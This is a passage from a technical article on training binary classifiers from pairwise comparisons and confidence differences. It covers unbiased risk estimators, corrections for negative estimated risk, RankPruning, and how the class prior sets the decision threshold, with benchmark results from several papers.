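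The general version uses densities, which describe how common each kind of example is within a group. Let p+ and p- be the densities of the positive and negative classes, and let w and v be the densities of the winners and losers. The shares above give

w = (π+ p+ + π-² p-) / (1 − π+π-)

v = (π+² p+ + π- p-) / (1 − π+π-).

Multiplying v by π- makes its negative part equal to the negative part of w, so subtracting removes the negatives altogether. What remains is

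w − π- v = π+ p+.

In the same way, v − π+ w = π- p-. These are the two weighted densities that the classification risk needs.

Write ℓ(x, +1) for the loss on example x if it is positive and ℓ(x, −1) for the loss if it is negative. Substituting the two differences into the risk and averaging over pairs gives Feng and colleagues' estimator. Each pair, with winner x and loser x′, contributes

ℓ(x, +1) − π+ ℓ(x, −1) + ℓ(x′, −1) − π- ℓ(x′, +1).

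The forum from earlier, where π+ is 0.4, shows that the formula works. At threshold 0 the model there flags comments A, B and C, and from the class posteriors it is wrong about 26% of postings. If a labeller made comparisons by Feng and colleagues' rules, the model would flag 66.8% of the winners and 49.7% of the losers. With the 0-1 loss, the estimator's expected value is

0.332 − 0.4 × 0.668 + 0.497 − 0.6 × 0.503 = 0.26.

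The subtraction works whenever both classes exist. Same-or-different marks also require one class to be more common than the other, because the formulas that Chiang and Sugiyama list for them divide by π+ − π−, which is zero when the classes are equally common. In that case, swapping the names of the two classes would leave the marks unchanged. Comparisons don't have this problem because the winners always contain the larger share of positives.

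### What "unbiased" buys

The estimator is unbiased, so its errors for any fixed classifier average out over many possible samples of comparisons. This holds for any loss and any kind of model, so a trainer can minimise the estimate with ordinary training software. The trainer can also compute it on held-out comparisons to choose between models without any labels for individual points.

The same subtraction works for other quantities averaged over the classes. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) applies it to multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match actual frequencies within each of many groups.

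But an unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one sample. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the loss is 0-1 and the classifier is perfect. A (+,−) pair contributes −1, because both examples are on the correct side of the threshold and the formula subtracts 1/2 for each. A pair with matching labels contributes 1/2. A third of the pairs are (+,−), so the average is zero, which is the true risk. But with 100 pairs the standard error is about 0.07, and nearly half of all samples would give the classifier a negative estimated risk. With 100 point labels, the estimate would always be exactly zero.

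Feng and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the classifier can suffer from this noise. Let ĝ be the classifier with the lowest estimated risk and g* the one with the lowest true risk in the same family of models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(ĝ) − R(g*) ≤ 4ρ(1 + π+)C₁ + 4ρ(1 + π-)C₂ + 6M √(ln(8/δ) / 2n).

Here n is the number of pairs, M is the largest possible loss, and ρ limits how steeply the loss changes with the score. C₁ and C₂ are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well the model family can fit random labels on n winners or n losers. For standard model families with bounded weights, the complexities, and therefore the whole bound, shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. Ordinary training on point labels has the same rate, and no method can improve on that rate without further assumptions.

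This rate is more useful than the bound's numerical value. With 10,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is about a tenth of the largest possible loss. The bound also compares ĝ only with the best model in the family, which may be poor.

The error bound also doesn't reflect how hard a rare class is to learn. The factors 1 + π+ and 1 + π- always add up to 3, so the bound doesn't grow much when one class is rare. But if only 1% of examples are positive, a classifier that labels every example negative has an error rate of 1%, so an error bound of a few percentage points would be useless.

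### A special case of learning from two unlabelled sets

The estimator doesn't use the pairing between winners and losers, so shuffling the losers among the pairs leaves the average unchanged. Once the comparisons have sorted the examples into winners and losers, the trainer has an unlabelled-unlabelled problem, like the one with the politics and gardening boards.

The general solution to that problem came from Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*. They proved that a single unlabelled set is not enough to rewrite the risk, even if the trainer knows its share of positives, but that two sets with different shares are enough. If the shares are θ and θ′, with θ the larger, the risk is the sum of four averages:

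| Average of | Over the set with share | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ(x, +1) | θ | (1 − θ′)π+ / (θ − θ′) |
| ℓ(x, −1) | θ | −θ′π- / (θ − θ′) |
| ℓ(x, −1) | θ′ | θπ- / (θ − θ′) |
| ℓ(x, +1) | θ′ | −(1 − θ)π+ / (θ − θ′) |

Setting θ to the winners' share and θ′ to the losers' share reduces the weights to 1, −π+, 1 and −π-, which gives Feng and colleagues' formula. With comparisons, both shares follow from π+, so the trainer needs just that number instead of three.

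The two sets are less informative when their shares are close together. Lu and colleagues trained networks on pairs of unlabelled sets to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The error rate was 2.3% with shares of 90% and 10%, 3.0% with 80% and 20%, and 4.2% with 70% and 30%. When the two classes are equally common, comparisons give shares of 67% and 33%, which are slightly closer together than 70% and 30%.

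### How the estimated risk falls below zero

The estimator can be negative because it subtracts losses, even though the true risk can't be, since no loss is negative. For example, with equally common classes and the logistic loss, the estimate from a single pair is negative when the model gives the winner a score of 2 and the loser a score of −1.

| Term | Loss | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
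| winner as positive, ℓ(x, +1) | 0.127 | 1 | 0.127 |
| winner as negative, ℓ(x, −1) | 2.127 | −0.5 | −1.063 |
| loser as negative, ℓ(x′, −1) | 0.313 | 1 | 0.313 |
| loser as positive, ℓ(x′, +1) | 1.313 | −0.5 | −0.657 |

The total is about −1.28. Doubling both scores, to 4 and −2, lowers it to about −2.93, and scores of 10 and −10 lower it to about −10. There is no floor. For the logistic loss, ℓ(x, −1) is always ℓ(x, +1) plus the score, so with equal classes the estimator can be rewritten as

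½ [ℓ(x, +1) + ℓ(x′, −1)] − ½ [g(x) − g(x′)].

The first part shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident, while the second rewards the model without limit for moving the winner's score further above the loser's.

For a fixed model, the misplaced examples offset this reward. A third of the winners are negative, and a good model gives them low scores, which makes ℓ(x, +1) large for those winners. But a flexible network can memorise the training set and give every winner a high score, including the negative ones. The large losses then disappear while the subtracted terms remain, so the estimated risk falls sharply even as the classifier gets worse on new examples. A linear model usually can't fit every winner separately, so this problem affects it less.

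*Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in experiments with linear models and deep networks on two image datasets, using two losses and sets with 60% and 40% positives. When the estimated training risk fell below zero, the error on test images tended to start rising. A linear model whose estimated risk stayed above zero did reasonably well. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, did not solve the problem. These results show a correlation, but the arithmetic above suggests a plausible cause.

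Their remedy is to split the estimate into a part for each class, and to stop either part from being negative. For comparisons, the two parts are

positive class: average of ℓ(x, +1) over winners − π- × average of ℓ(x′, +1) over losers

negative class: average of ℓ(x′, −1) over losers − π+ × average of ℓ(x, −1) over winners.

Each part estimates a class's share of the population times its expected loss, which can't be negative. In the example, the two parts are −0.53 and −0.75. The *ReLU correction* replaces a negative part with zero, which would make the total 0. The *absolute-value correction* removes the minus sign, which would make the total 1.28. In practice, the trainer applies the correction to averages over a batch of pairs, since a single pair often gives a negative value even for a good model.

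When the ReLU correction sets a part to zero, small changes to the model no longer affect that part, so the model learns nothing about that class from the batch. Lu and colleagues object that this wastes data. With the absolute value correction, training instead raises the negative part towards zero, which partly undoes the memorising.

Both corrections can only raise the estimate, so they bias it upward. For a fixed classifier, this bias shrinks as the sample grows, because the averages get closer to their true values and rarely need correcting. Feng and colleagues found that the corrections helped deep networks but made little difference to linear models.

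### Treating the comparisons as noisy labels

Feng and colleagues' other approach starts with the shortcut of labeling winners positive and losers negative, then tries to remove the wrong labels. Under their model, π+ alone is enough to calculate how many labels are wrong.

| | Formula | If π+ = 0.5 | If π+ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners that are really negative | π-² / (1 − π+π-) | 33% | 76% |
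| Losers that are really positive | π+² / (1 − π+π-) | 33% | 5% |
| Positives labelled negative | π+ / (1 + π+) | 33% | 17% |
| Negatives labelled positive | π- / (1 + π-) | 33% | 44% |

*RankPruning*, a method that Northcutt and colleagues published in 2017, uses these rates to select examples. The trainer scores all the winners and losers with the current model, then keeps the highest-scoring winners, in the proportion that should be positive, and the lowest-scoring losers, in the proportion that should be negative. With 1,000 pairs and π+ = 0.2, the trainer keeps the top 238 winners and the bottom 952 losers. These examples are then used as ordinary labelled data, with weights to make up for the positives and negatives that ended up in the wrong group. The selection should improve as the model does. The method subtracts no losses, so the estimated risk can't fall below zero.

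This works exactly only if the model scores every true positive above every true negative. Otherwise, some of the kept examples have the wrong label, and training on them can reinforce the model's mistakes. Feng and colleagues recommend comparisons for tasks where the classes overlap and even experienced labellers make mistakes, but in such tasks no model that sees only the features can separate the classes perfectly.

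The noisy-label approach has a further problem when one class is rarer than the other. Each discarded pair contains one positive and one negative, so discarding pairs makes the rarer class even rarer. If a fifth of the population is positive, only a seventh of the examples in the kept pairs are. Lu and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch, since standard noisy-label methods assume that corruption changes the labels but not the mix of examples, which isn't true of two sets with arbitrary shares of positives. RankPruning's weights restore the mix in the kept pairs, not the mix in the population. With overlapping classes, this gives too little weight to errors on the rarer one, though it wouldn't change the best classifier if the classes were perfectly separable.

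To make the selection steadier, Feng and colleagues add a *teacher*, a second copy of the model whose parameters are a running average of the first model's. After each training step t,

teacher(t) = α × teacher(t − 1) + (1 − α) × model(t),

where α is a number a little below 1. With α = 0.99, the teacher averages over roughly the last hundred steps, so a few bad batches barely affect it. Training then adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the model's outputs and the teacher's. This discourages the model from swinging about as the selected examples change, but it doesn't remove the need for separable classes. The version with a teacher was the most accurate in most of Feng and colleagues' tests with deep networks, though not always with linear models.

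### Do labellers make comparisons this way?

The results so far depend on how the labeller makes the pairs. The estimator is unbiased if the labeller works from the true labels, leaves pairs with matching labels in random order, and discards every (−,+) pair. Feng and colleagues also allow the labeller to swap the examples in a (−,+) pair, but their formulas describe only discarding.

With equal classes, swapping raises the winners' share of positives to the 75% mentioned earlier and lowers the losers' share to 25%. The expected estimate for a perfect classifier is then no longer zero. With the 0-1 loss, it is −0.25, because the mixed pairs, which make up half of the total, contribute −1 each and the rest contribute 1/2 each. With the logistic loss and well-separated classes, the expected estimate has no lower limit, so a model's scores could grow towards infinity during training even with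 unlimited data.

This is easy to repair, because swapped pairs still form two mixtures of the same two classes. The winners' share of positives is 1 − π-² and the losers' share is π+². Putting those into the general formula for two unlabelled sets gives a new contribution for each pair:

½ [(1 + π+) ℓ(x, +1) − π+ ℓ(x, −1) + (1 + π-) ℓ(x′, −1) − π- ℓ(x′, +1)].

This version is unbiased for swapped pairs. It also uses every pair, and the shares of positives in the two groups differ more than when pairs are discarded.

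Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Binary Classification with Confidence Difference*, compared discarding with swapping in a small experiment and found that the two methods performed about equally well. They had expected swapping to do much better because discarding loses data, and they suggest that the changed mixtures may have cancelled the benefit. However, discarding never loses more than a quarter of the pairs. The experiment used the version with a teacher, so it doesn't show how much swapping biases the original estimator.

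The mismatch may also explain why accuracy fell in 15 of 16 cases when Tate and colleagues tested both corrections on eight datasets with π+ = 0.7. Their definitions keep every pair, which implies swapping. If so, a good classifier's expected estimate is below zero, and a correction that treats negative values as overfitting penalises good classifiers.

A more serious problem arises if the labeller simply says which example is more likely to be positive. Feng and colleagues introduce comparisons this way, and it is much closer to what the eye doctors did when they picked the more severe of two photographs. If a doctor can see which of two diseased eyes is worse, their photographs won't be in random order.

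On the forum, if a labeller ordered every pair by η, 57% of winners and 23% of losers would be offensive, fairly close to the 53% and 21% that discarding would give. But the model that flags A, B and C now has an expected estimate of −0.20, although it is still wrong on 26% of postings. The offensive comments among the winners are now disproportionately blatant ones, like A, so the winners are not a mixture of the two original classes and the subtraction doesn't recover those classes.

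Correcting the shares therefore can't fix the estimator. When η is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier privacy example, the shares already match those in Feng and colleagues' model with equal classes. But the best possible classifier's estimated risk is −0.25 on average, while its true risk is 0.25.

The bias can also put the threshold in the wrong place. With the 0-1 loss, flagging a winner lowers the estimate by 1 + π+, and flagging a loser raises it by 1 + π-. Suppose an example ranks above a fraction F of the population, with no ties. It wins a random comparison with probability F and loses with probability 1 − F, so flagging it lowers the expected estimate only if

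(1 + π+) F > (1 + π-)(1 − F).

Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the estimate flags the points where F is above (1 + π-)/3. These are the top (1 + π+)/3 of the population, whatever the actual values of η.

| How the labeller makes pairs | Positive winners, equal and almost separable classes | What the estimator learns to flag if π+ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| discards (−,+) pairs | 66.7% | examples with η above 0.5 |
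| swaps (−,+) pairs | 75% | examples with η above 0.4 |
| orders every pair by η | 75% | the top 40% of examples |

When the classes are well separated, the lower cut-off caused by swapping has little effect, because few examples have an η between 0.4 and 0.5. Ordering by η is far more damaging. If a fifth of patients clearly have a disease, the classifier flags all of them and an equal number of healthy people. Its error rate is 20%, the same as if it had flagged nobody, even though it ranks the patients perfectly. If the classes are well separated and equal in size, it correctly flags the top half, so a test on balanced data could miss the problem.

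The published experiments used data generated from known labels rather than human judgements, so they don't settle whether the method works with human comparisons. Feng and colleagues generated the two groups directly from the noise rates that their model predicts, without creating any pairs. Tate and colleagues define the winner as the example with the higher η, and still describe the estimator as unbiased, but they generated their comparisons from the true labels.

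## How accurate are such classifiers, and what do richer comparisons add?

Using simulated comparisons, the best methods that Feng and colleagues tested correctly classified about 93% of the handwritten digits in one dataset and 80% to 84% of the photographs in another. Accuracy rises if the labeller also says how far apart the two examples are, but that is close to asking for the probabilities themselves.

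### Accuracy from comparisons alone

Feng and colleagues used eight datasets. They trained neural networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), Kuzushiji-MNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They trained linear models on USPS, Pendigits and Optdigits (three smaller sets of digits) and CNAE-9 (short business descriptions). Each dataset has nine or ten classes, which they merged into two, such as even and odd digits or animals and vehicles.

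They set the class prior to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, gave every method its true value, and repeated the sampling and training five times. They corrupted the true labels at the rates their model predicts instead of asking people to compare examples. The training sets had 20,000 examples for CIFAR-10 and 4,000 for USPS.

| Method | CIFAR-10, π+ = 0.2 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.8 | USPS, π+ = 0.2 | USPS, 0.5 | USPS, 0.8 |
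|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always guess the commoner class | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| winners as positives, losers as negatives | 0.499 | 0.470 | 0.371 | 0.752 | 0.913 | 0.731 |
| risk estimator, absolute-value correction | 0.833 | 0.712 | 0.827 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.900 |
| RankPruning | 0.840 | 0.793 | 0.843 | 0.931 | 0.925 | 0.934 |
| RankPruning with a teacher | 0.841 | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.927 | 0.926 | 0.937 |

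The first row is simple arithmetic and assumes that the test set has the same class prior as the population. The CIFAR-10 results look less impressive beside it, because the best method beats guessing by about 30 percentage points when the classes are equally common but by only 4 at the other two priors.

The teacher made almost no difference on these two datasets. On CNAE-9, which had only 400 training examples, the teacher lowered accuracy from 0.780 to 0.687 at π+ = 0.2 and raised it from 0.672 to 0.787 at π+ = 0.5. Correcting for negative risk raised the risk estimator's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.584 to 0.833 at π+ = 0.2.

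### Why training winners against losers goes wrong

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the shortcut in the second row of the table cuts at η = π+, as noted earlier, instead of 1/2. This follows from the densities of the two groups. Subtracting the formula for the losers, v, from the formula for the winners, w, gives

w − v = π+π- (p+ − p-) / (1 − π+π-).

An example is therefore more common among winners than losers exactly when p+(x) is greater than p-(x). By Bayes' rule,

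p+(x) / p-(x) = [η(x) / (1 − η(x))] × [π- / π+],

which is above 1 when η(x) is above π+.

The shortcut still gets the order right. Among all the winners and losers with features x, the share that are winners is

(π- + π+η) / (1 + π- + (π+ − π-)η),

which rises steadily with η. A model that learned this share perfectly would rank examples perfectly, and its AUC would be as high as the features allow.

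| Share of winners among examples that are | π+ = 0.2 | π+ = 0.5 | π+ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| certainly negative (η = 0) | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| borderline (η = 1/2) | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| certainly positive (η = 1) | 83% | 67% | 56% |

If the class prior is known, the trainer can easily fix this by flagging examples whose predicted share is above (1 + π-)/3, the middle row of the table, instead of above one half. This would have been a fairer baseline, since Feng and colleagues' methods also use the class prior.

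The USPS results show the pattern we would expect from a misplaced cut-off. At π+ = 0.5, where the cut-off is correct, the shortcut scores 0.913, slightly above the uncorrected risk estimator's 0.911. At 0.2 and 0.8 it scores 0.752 and 0.731, which is worse than always guessing the more common class. The shortcut's accuracy also drops on both sides of 0.5 for the other three datasets with linear models.

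But the cut-off alone can't explain a drop this large. The rule, to flag examples where p+ exceeds p-, is the same at every prior. If the classifier followed it as closely at a prior of 0.2 as at 0.5, its error rate within each class would stay the same, and its accuracy would be at least 0.86 however the errors were divided between the classes.

The shares in the table suggest that the other errors come from digits close to the cut-off. At π+ = 0.2, a digit that is certainly negative still has a 44% chance of being a winner, only 6 points below the cut-off, so a linear model trained on a few thousand noisy labels can easily misclassify it. At π+ = 0.8, the certain positives are the ones close to the cut-off. If this is right, most of the errors are false positives at 0.2 and false negatives at 0.8, and moving the cut-off would fix many of them.

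The shortcut's score of 0.470 on CIFAR-10 at π+ = 0.5 is harder to explain, because the cut-off is correct there. Feng and colleagues attribute the shortcut's unstable results with deep networks to overfitting. Overfitting can't fully explain this score, since a network that memorised labels that are right two-thirds of the time should still do better than chance.

### When the labeller also gives the size of the difference

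A comparison doesn't distinguish a pair with posteriors of 0.51 and 0.49 from one with 0.99 and 0.01. In *confidence-difference classification*, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, the labeller gives the difference itself:

c = η(x′) − η(x).

The trainer draws pairs at random and keeps all of them. Each pair contributes

½ [(π+ − c) ℓ(x, +1) + (π- + c) ℓ(x, −1) + (π+ + c) ℓ(x′, +1) + (π- − c) ℓ(x′, −1)].

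A trainer who knew η(x) would naturally weight the two losses on x by η(x) and 1 − η(x). The formula gives the first loss a weight of π+ − c, which equals η(x) + π+ − η(x′). Over random partners x′, η(x′) averages π+, so the weight averages η(x).

On the forum, where π+ is 0.4, comment C (the sarcastic remark) has a posterior of 0.40. Its weight as a positive is −0.10 when its partner is A and 0.75 when its partner is E. Over all five possible partners, the weights average exactly 0.40.

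Exact differences therefore determine every probability η(x) up to one added constant, which can be found from the class prior. The estimator's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does with plain comparisons. The estimated risk can also fall below zero because some weights are negative, so Wang and colleagues use the same two corrections.

Wang and colleagues tested this method against plain comparisons and point labels. They used a neural network for USPS instead of a linear model.

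| Training data | CIFAR-10, π+ = 0.2 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.8 | USPS, π+ = 0.2 | USPS, 0.5 | USPS, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| comparisons (RankPruning with a teacher) | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.821 | 0.894 | 0.860 | 0.933 |
| confidence differences (absolute-value correction) | 0.862 | 0.843 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.964 |
| point labels | 0.894 | 0.871 | 0.897 | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.983 |

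Training on confidence differences closed between 45% and 83% of the accuracy gap between training on comparisons and training on point labels. At π+ = 0.5, training on a tenth of the differences did about as well as or better than training on all the comparisons.

However, Wang and colleagues calculated the differences instead of collecting them from people. They trained a classifier on the true labels, used it to estimate η for each example, and subtracted the estimates, so their method learned indirectly from the true labels. It's unclear whether a doctor could say that one patient's probability of having a disease is 0.15 higher than another's. A doctor who could do that could probably give the two probabilities as well.

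### Wrong priors and wrong differences

In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that trainers rarely know the class prior or the exact differences. The 2023 paper bounds how much errors in these values can increase the classifier's excess risk. An error in the class prior adds at most 4M times its size, where M is the largest possible loss, and errors in the differences add at most 4M times their average size. The remaining terms of the bound double.

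If the prior used in training is 0.1 too high, the estimator treats every example as 0.1 more likely to be positive than it is, so the classifier labels an example positive when η exceeds 0.4 instead of 0.5. Wang and colleagues tested wrong priors on MNIST and Pendigits, giving the method 0.4 or 0.6 when the true prior was 0.5. Accuracy fell in some cases, and they conclude that estimating the prior accurately is important.

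Random errors in the differences do less harm than the bound suggests. The estimator is linear in c, so errors that average zero for every pair cancel out over many pairs. Consistent exaggeration doesn't cancel. If labellers multiply every difference by k, the classifier cuts at

η = π+ + (½ − π+) / k.

With π+ = 0.2, the cut-off moves to 0.35 if labellers double every difference and to 0.8 if they halve every difference. With π+ = 0.5, it doesn't move in either case. Wang and colleagues tested noisy differences only at π+ = 0.5, with random multipliers that averaged 1, so their results don't show how well the method works when labellers habitually overstate or understate differences.

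Their one test outside the standard benchmarks used KuaiRec, a dataset from a short-video app. They treated the fraction of a video that a user watched as the probability that the user liked it, and calculated the differences in this probability between videos for the same user. The hit ratio, which measures how often a recommended list contains a suitable item, was 0.570 for confidence differences, 0.469 for point labels and 0.179 for comparisons with a teacher.

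Bayesian personalised ranking, a standard recommendation method that also learns from which of two items a user prefers, scored 0.464. It trains directly on the difference between the two items' scores and doesn't learn a cut-off. The poor result for comparisons is therefore due to the classification method at least as much as to the data, and someone who only needs a ranking has little reason to use that method.

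### Doing without the class prior

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Learning from Weak Supervision*, treat the true labels as hidden and let the model fill them in, a technique called *expectation-maximisation*. Suppose the model currently gives the winner a probability p of being positive and the loser a probability q. The comparison rules out only the case where the winner is negative and the loser is positive, so the pair is allowed with probability

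1 − (1 − p)q.

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the probability that the pair is allowed is 0.8. Given that it is allowed, the winner is positive with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the loser with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The model trains on these updated probabilities as if they were labels, while also learning to make the observed comparisons more likely.

Chen and colleagues tested a method that doesn't use the class prior, π+, in training, and it was more accurate than all of the earlier methods. They report an improvement of 10.23% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, which they merged into two. Their table of results shows smaller gains. At π+ = 0.8, accuracy was 80.5%, which was 9.0 points above the next best method. At π+ = 0.5, it was 83.2%, a gain of at most 1.4 points.

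A classifier that labels every example positive, or every example negative, would also satisfy every comparison. In the simulated data, comparisons between examples with the same label have random outcomes, which helps the method find the real boundary because a line through the middle of a class would contradict some of them. If a labeller ordered every pair by η, any threshold on η would fit the comparisons equally well. Chen and colleagues also used the true test labels during evaluation to match the model's two predicted classes to the real ones.

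They also tested confidence differences from CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, instead of from a classifier trained for the task. On CIFAR-10 with π+ = 0.4, the absolute-value version of Wang and colleagues' method scored 88.6% with CLIP's differences and 90.1% with the trained classifier's, although results varied widely between runs. This is somewhat better evidence that the method could work with confidence differences from an outside source.

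### Combining two kinds of answer

Another way to enrich comparisons is to collect a second label for each pair. *Learning from Similarity-Confidence and Confidence-Difference* (Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) combines the difference c with the probability that the two examples belong to the same class. On CIFAR-10 at π+ = 0.2, accuracy was 0.868 with differences alone, 0.884 with both labels, and 0.895 with point labels. At π+ = 0.5, using both was slightly less accurate than using differences alone (0.837 compared with 0.842).

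On Kuzushiji-MNIST, the same-class probability raised accuracy from 0.866 to 0.901 when the classes were equally common (π+ = 0.5). The suggestion that it contributes little in this case therefore can't be true in general.

Exact answers to both questions almost determine the posteriors of a pair. Comments B and C from the forum share a class with probability 0.49, and B is 0.15 more likely to be offensive. Their posteriors must then be either 0.55 and 0.40, which are correct, or 0.60 and 0.45. The method therefore needs labellers who give very precise answers.

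In a companion paper, Tate and colleagues use two simpler answers, a same-or-different mark and a comparison. Their method gives each loss a weight that depends on both the mark and whether the example won. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at π+ = 0.7, without corrections for negative risk:

| Training data | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| comparisons | 0.698 | 0.497 |
| same-or-different marks | 0.680 | 0.728 |
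| both | 0.820 | 0.930 |

The model trained on comparisons alone learned essentially nothing. Its AUC is what random scores would give, and calling every example positive would give an accuracy of 0.70. The joint method beat plain comparisons on all eight datasets, but it didn't always beat a weighted average of the two separate estimators. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, it scored 0.849, while the best weighted average, with a correction, scored 0.925.

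Tate and colleagues leave a simpler use of this data out of their comparison. They generated both answers from the true labels, so if the two examples belong to different classes, the winner must be positive and the loser negative. At π+ = 0.7, this gives exact labels for both examples in 42% of the pairs. A trainer could discard the other pairs and train on those labels in the ordinary way, using the class prior to weight the two classes. Without this baseline, it's hard to tell whether the gain comes from the joint estimator or from the labels that the two answers reveal.

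Better accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a classifier's probabilities are reliable. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* includes a formula for checking them with comparisons, but its experiments use other kinds of weak supervision. On four tabular datasets, with six types of model and ten random seeds, error estimates from two unlabelled sets mostly agreed with those from true labels. The same should hold for comparisons that follow Feng and colleagues' model, since those comparisons form two such sets. Agreement was worse when the supervision consisted of estimated probabilities, probably because the estimates were wrong. Confidence differences could have the same problem. Models trained on weak supervision also tended to be less well calibrated to begin with.

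### How far to trust the benchmarks

Results for the same method on the same dataset vary a great deal between papers. For CIFAR-10 at π+ = 0.5:

| Method | Feng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| risk estimator, absolute-value correction | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.918 |
| RankPruning with a teacher | 0.795 | 0.779 | 0.933 |

Reported accuracy for the same method often varies more between papers than accuracy varies between methods. Wang and colleagues found that, at π+ = 0.2, both corrected versions of the risk estimator scored 0.800 on all eight datasets, with almost no variation between runs, which is the score a classifier gets by labelling everything negative. Feng and colleagues had reported 0.898 and 0.927 for the same two methods on Fashion-MNIST. Network design, training settings and the way comparisons are generated can all affect the results,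 so a gain of one or two points in a single paper is weak evidence that a method is better.

The experiments show that a network can learn a useful classifier without any point labels, as long as the comparisons follow the assumed model and, for most methods, the class prior is known. They provide much less evidence about the situations that motivated the idea, because the benchmark classes overlap so little. People agree on whether 4 is an even number, and networks trained on point labels classify about 98% of the USPS digits correctly. These benchmarks therefore can't show whether comparisons help when labellers apply different standards.

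The lack of borderline cases also favours same-or-different marks, which Feng and colleagues criticised as unreliable near the boundary. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' method reached 97.4% accuracy with these marks and 94.2% with comparisons, though the class priors and the number of pairs also differed.

Testing on the retinal photographs that Hanif and colleagues used would be more informative, because experts compared some of them and many others have a reference diagnosis. If the experts ordered each pair by severity, Feng and colleagues' estimator should misplace the cut-off in the way described earlier. With a prior of 0.1, for example, it would flag about 37% of the photographs.

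## Where does the cut-off between positive and negative come from?

More comparisons would not correct that cut-off, because they only add information about how the examples are ordered. The trainer has to get the cut-off from another source, usually the class prior or a few examples labeled positive or negative.

### One order, two cut-offs

Suppose a second forum, for children, has stricter rules, so more of its postings count as offensive. The same five wordings appear there, again in equal numbers.

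| Comment | η on the first forum | η on the children's forum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Share of offensive postings | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Best cut-off | between B and C | between D and E |

A labeller who orders pairs by η gives the same answers on both forums, ranking A over B, B over C, and so on. A method given only those answers must produce the same classifier for both. If that classifier flags A and B, it misclassifies 22% of postings on the first forum and 38% on the children's forum. If it flags A to D, it misclassifies 42% on the first forum and 7% on the children's forum.

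Adding a constant to every score changes no comparison, so no algorithm can distinguish the original scores from the shifted ones without labels, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*. Reward models' scores lack a natural zero for the same reason. Stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't affect the order either. *Active Bipartite Ranking with Smooth Posterior Distributions* (Cheshire and Clémençon, 2026) describes every increasing transformation of η as an optimal ranking. For example, halving each η on the first forum keeps the order perfect but leaves no comment above one half.

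### Cutting the ranking at the class prior

A trainer who knows π+ can score a sample of unlabelled examples and set the threshold so that a fraction π+ of them score above it. On the first forum, this flags the top 40%, which is A and B. On the children's forum, flagging A to D comes closest to 76%, and both cut-offs are correct.

*A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* describes this rule as a reasonable choice when nobody has labelled any examples. The classifier flags as many examples as there are positives, so it misses one positive for every false alarm. Precision (the share of flagged examples that are positive) then equals recall (the share of positives that the classifier flags).

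The rule doesn't always minimise errors. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, but its symptoms are so vague that no patient's probability of having it exceeds 50%. The classifier with the fewest errors flags nobody, while the rule flags 10% of patients. The two classifiers agree more closely when the classes overlap less.

The same article reports how much the threshold matters in document classification. The training data contained only unlabelled documents and some keywords typical of the positive class. The researchers tried three cut-offs on each method's ranking: a default threshold, the share of documents that matched the keywords, and the true share of positives. The task was to separate subjective from objective text in one dataset, and newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey from other posts in the other.

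| Dataset and method | AUC | Accuracy, default threshold | Accuracy, keyword share | Accuracy, true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity, neural network | 0.881 | 71.4% | 80.2% | 80.1% |
| Subjectivity, random forest | 0.824 | 50.0% | 60.9% | 75.1% |
| Newsgroups, neural network | 0.964 | 68.4% | 95.1% | 96.5% |
| Newsgroups, random forest | 0.968 | 89.4% | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| Newsgroups, maximum entropy | 0.576 | 89.2% | 85.1% | 81.6% |

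Moving the threshold raised the neural network's accuracy on newsgroups from 68.4% to 96.5% without changing the order of the documents. The keyword share was a rough guess at the class prior, but using it gave most of that gain.

In the last row, accuracy falls as the threshold gets closer to the true share. The random forest's 89.4%, which didn't vary between runs, is probably the score for labeling every post negative, which would mean about 10.6% of posts are positive. Labeling a random 10.6% of posts positive would give about 81% accuracy. The maximum-entropy method, whose ranking was barely better than chance, scored 81.6%, because knowing the class prior can't correct a poor ranking.

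The class prior must also match the data the classifier will be used on. Documents collected from the internet, for example, may contain a different share of positives than the documents a company later wants to sort. If nobody can estimate the share, or if it is likely to change, the article recommends judging the model by its AUC or balanced error instead of its accuracy.

### Counting the discarded pairs

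Feng and colleagues point out that their model of how comparisons arise offers a way to estimate the class prior. Their labeller keeps a share K = 1 − π+π- of the pairs, and solving for the prior gives

π+ = ½ ± √(K − ¾).

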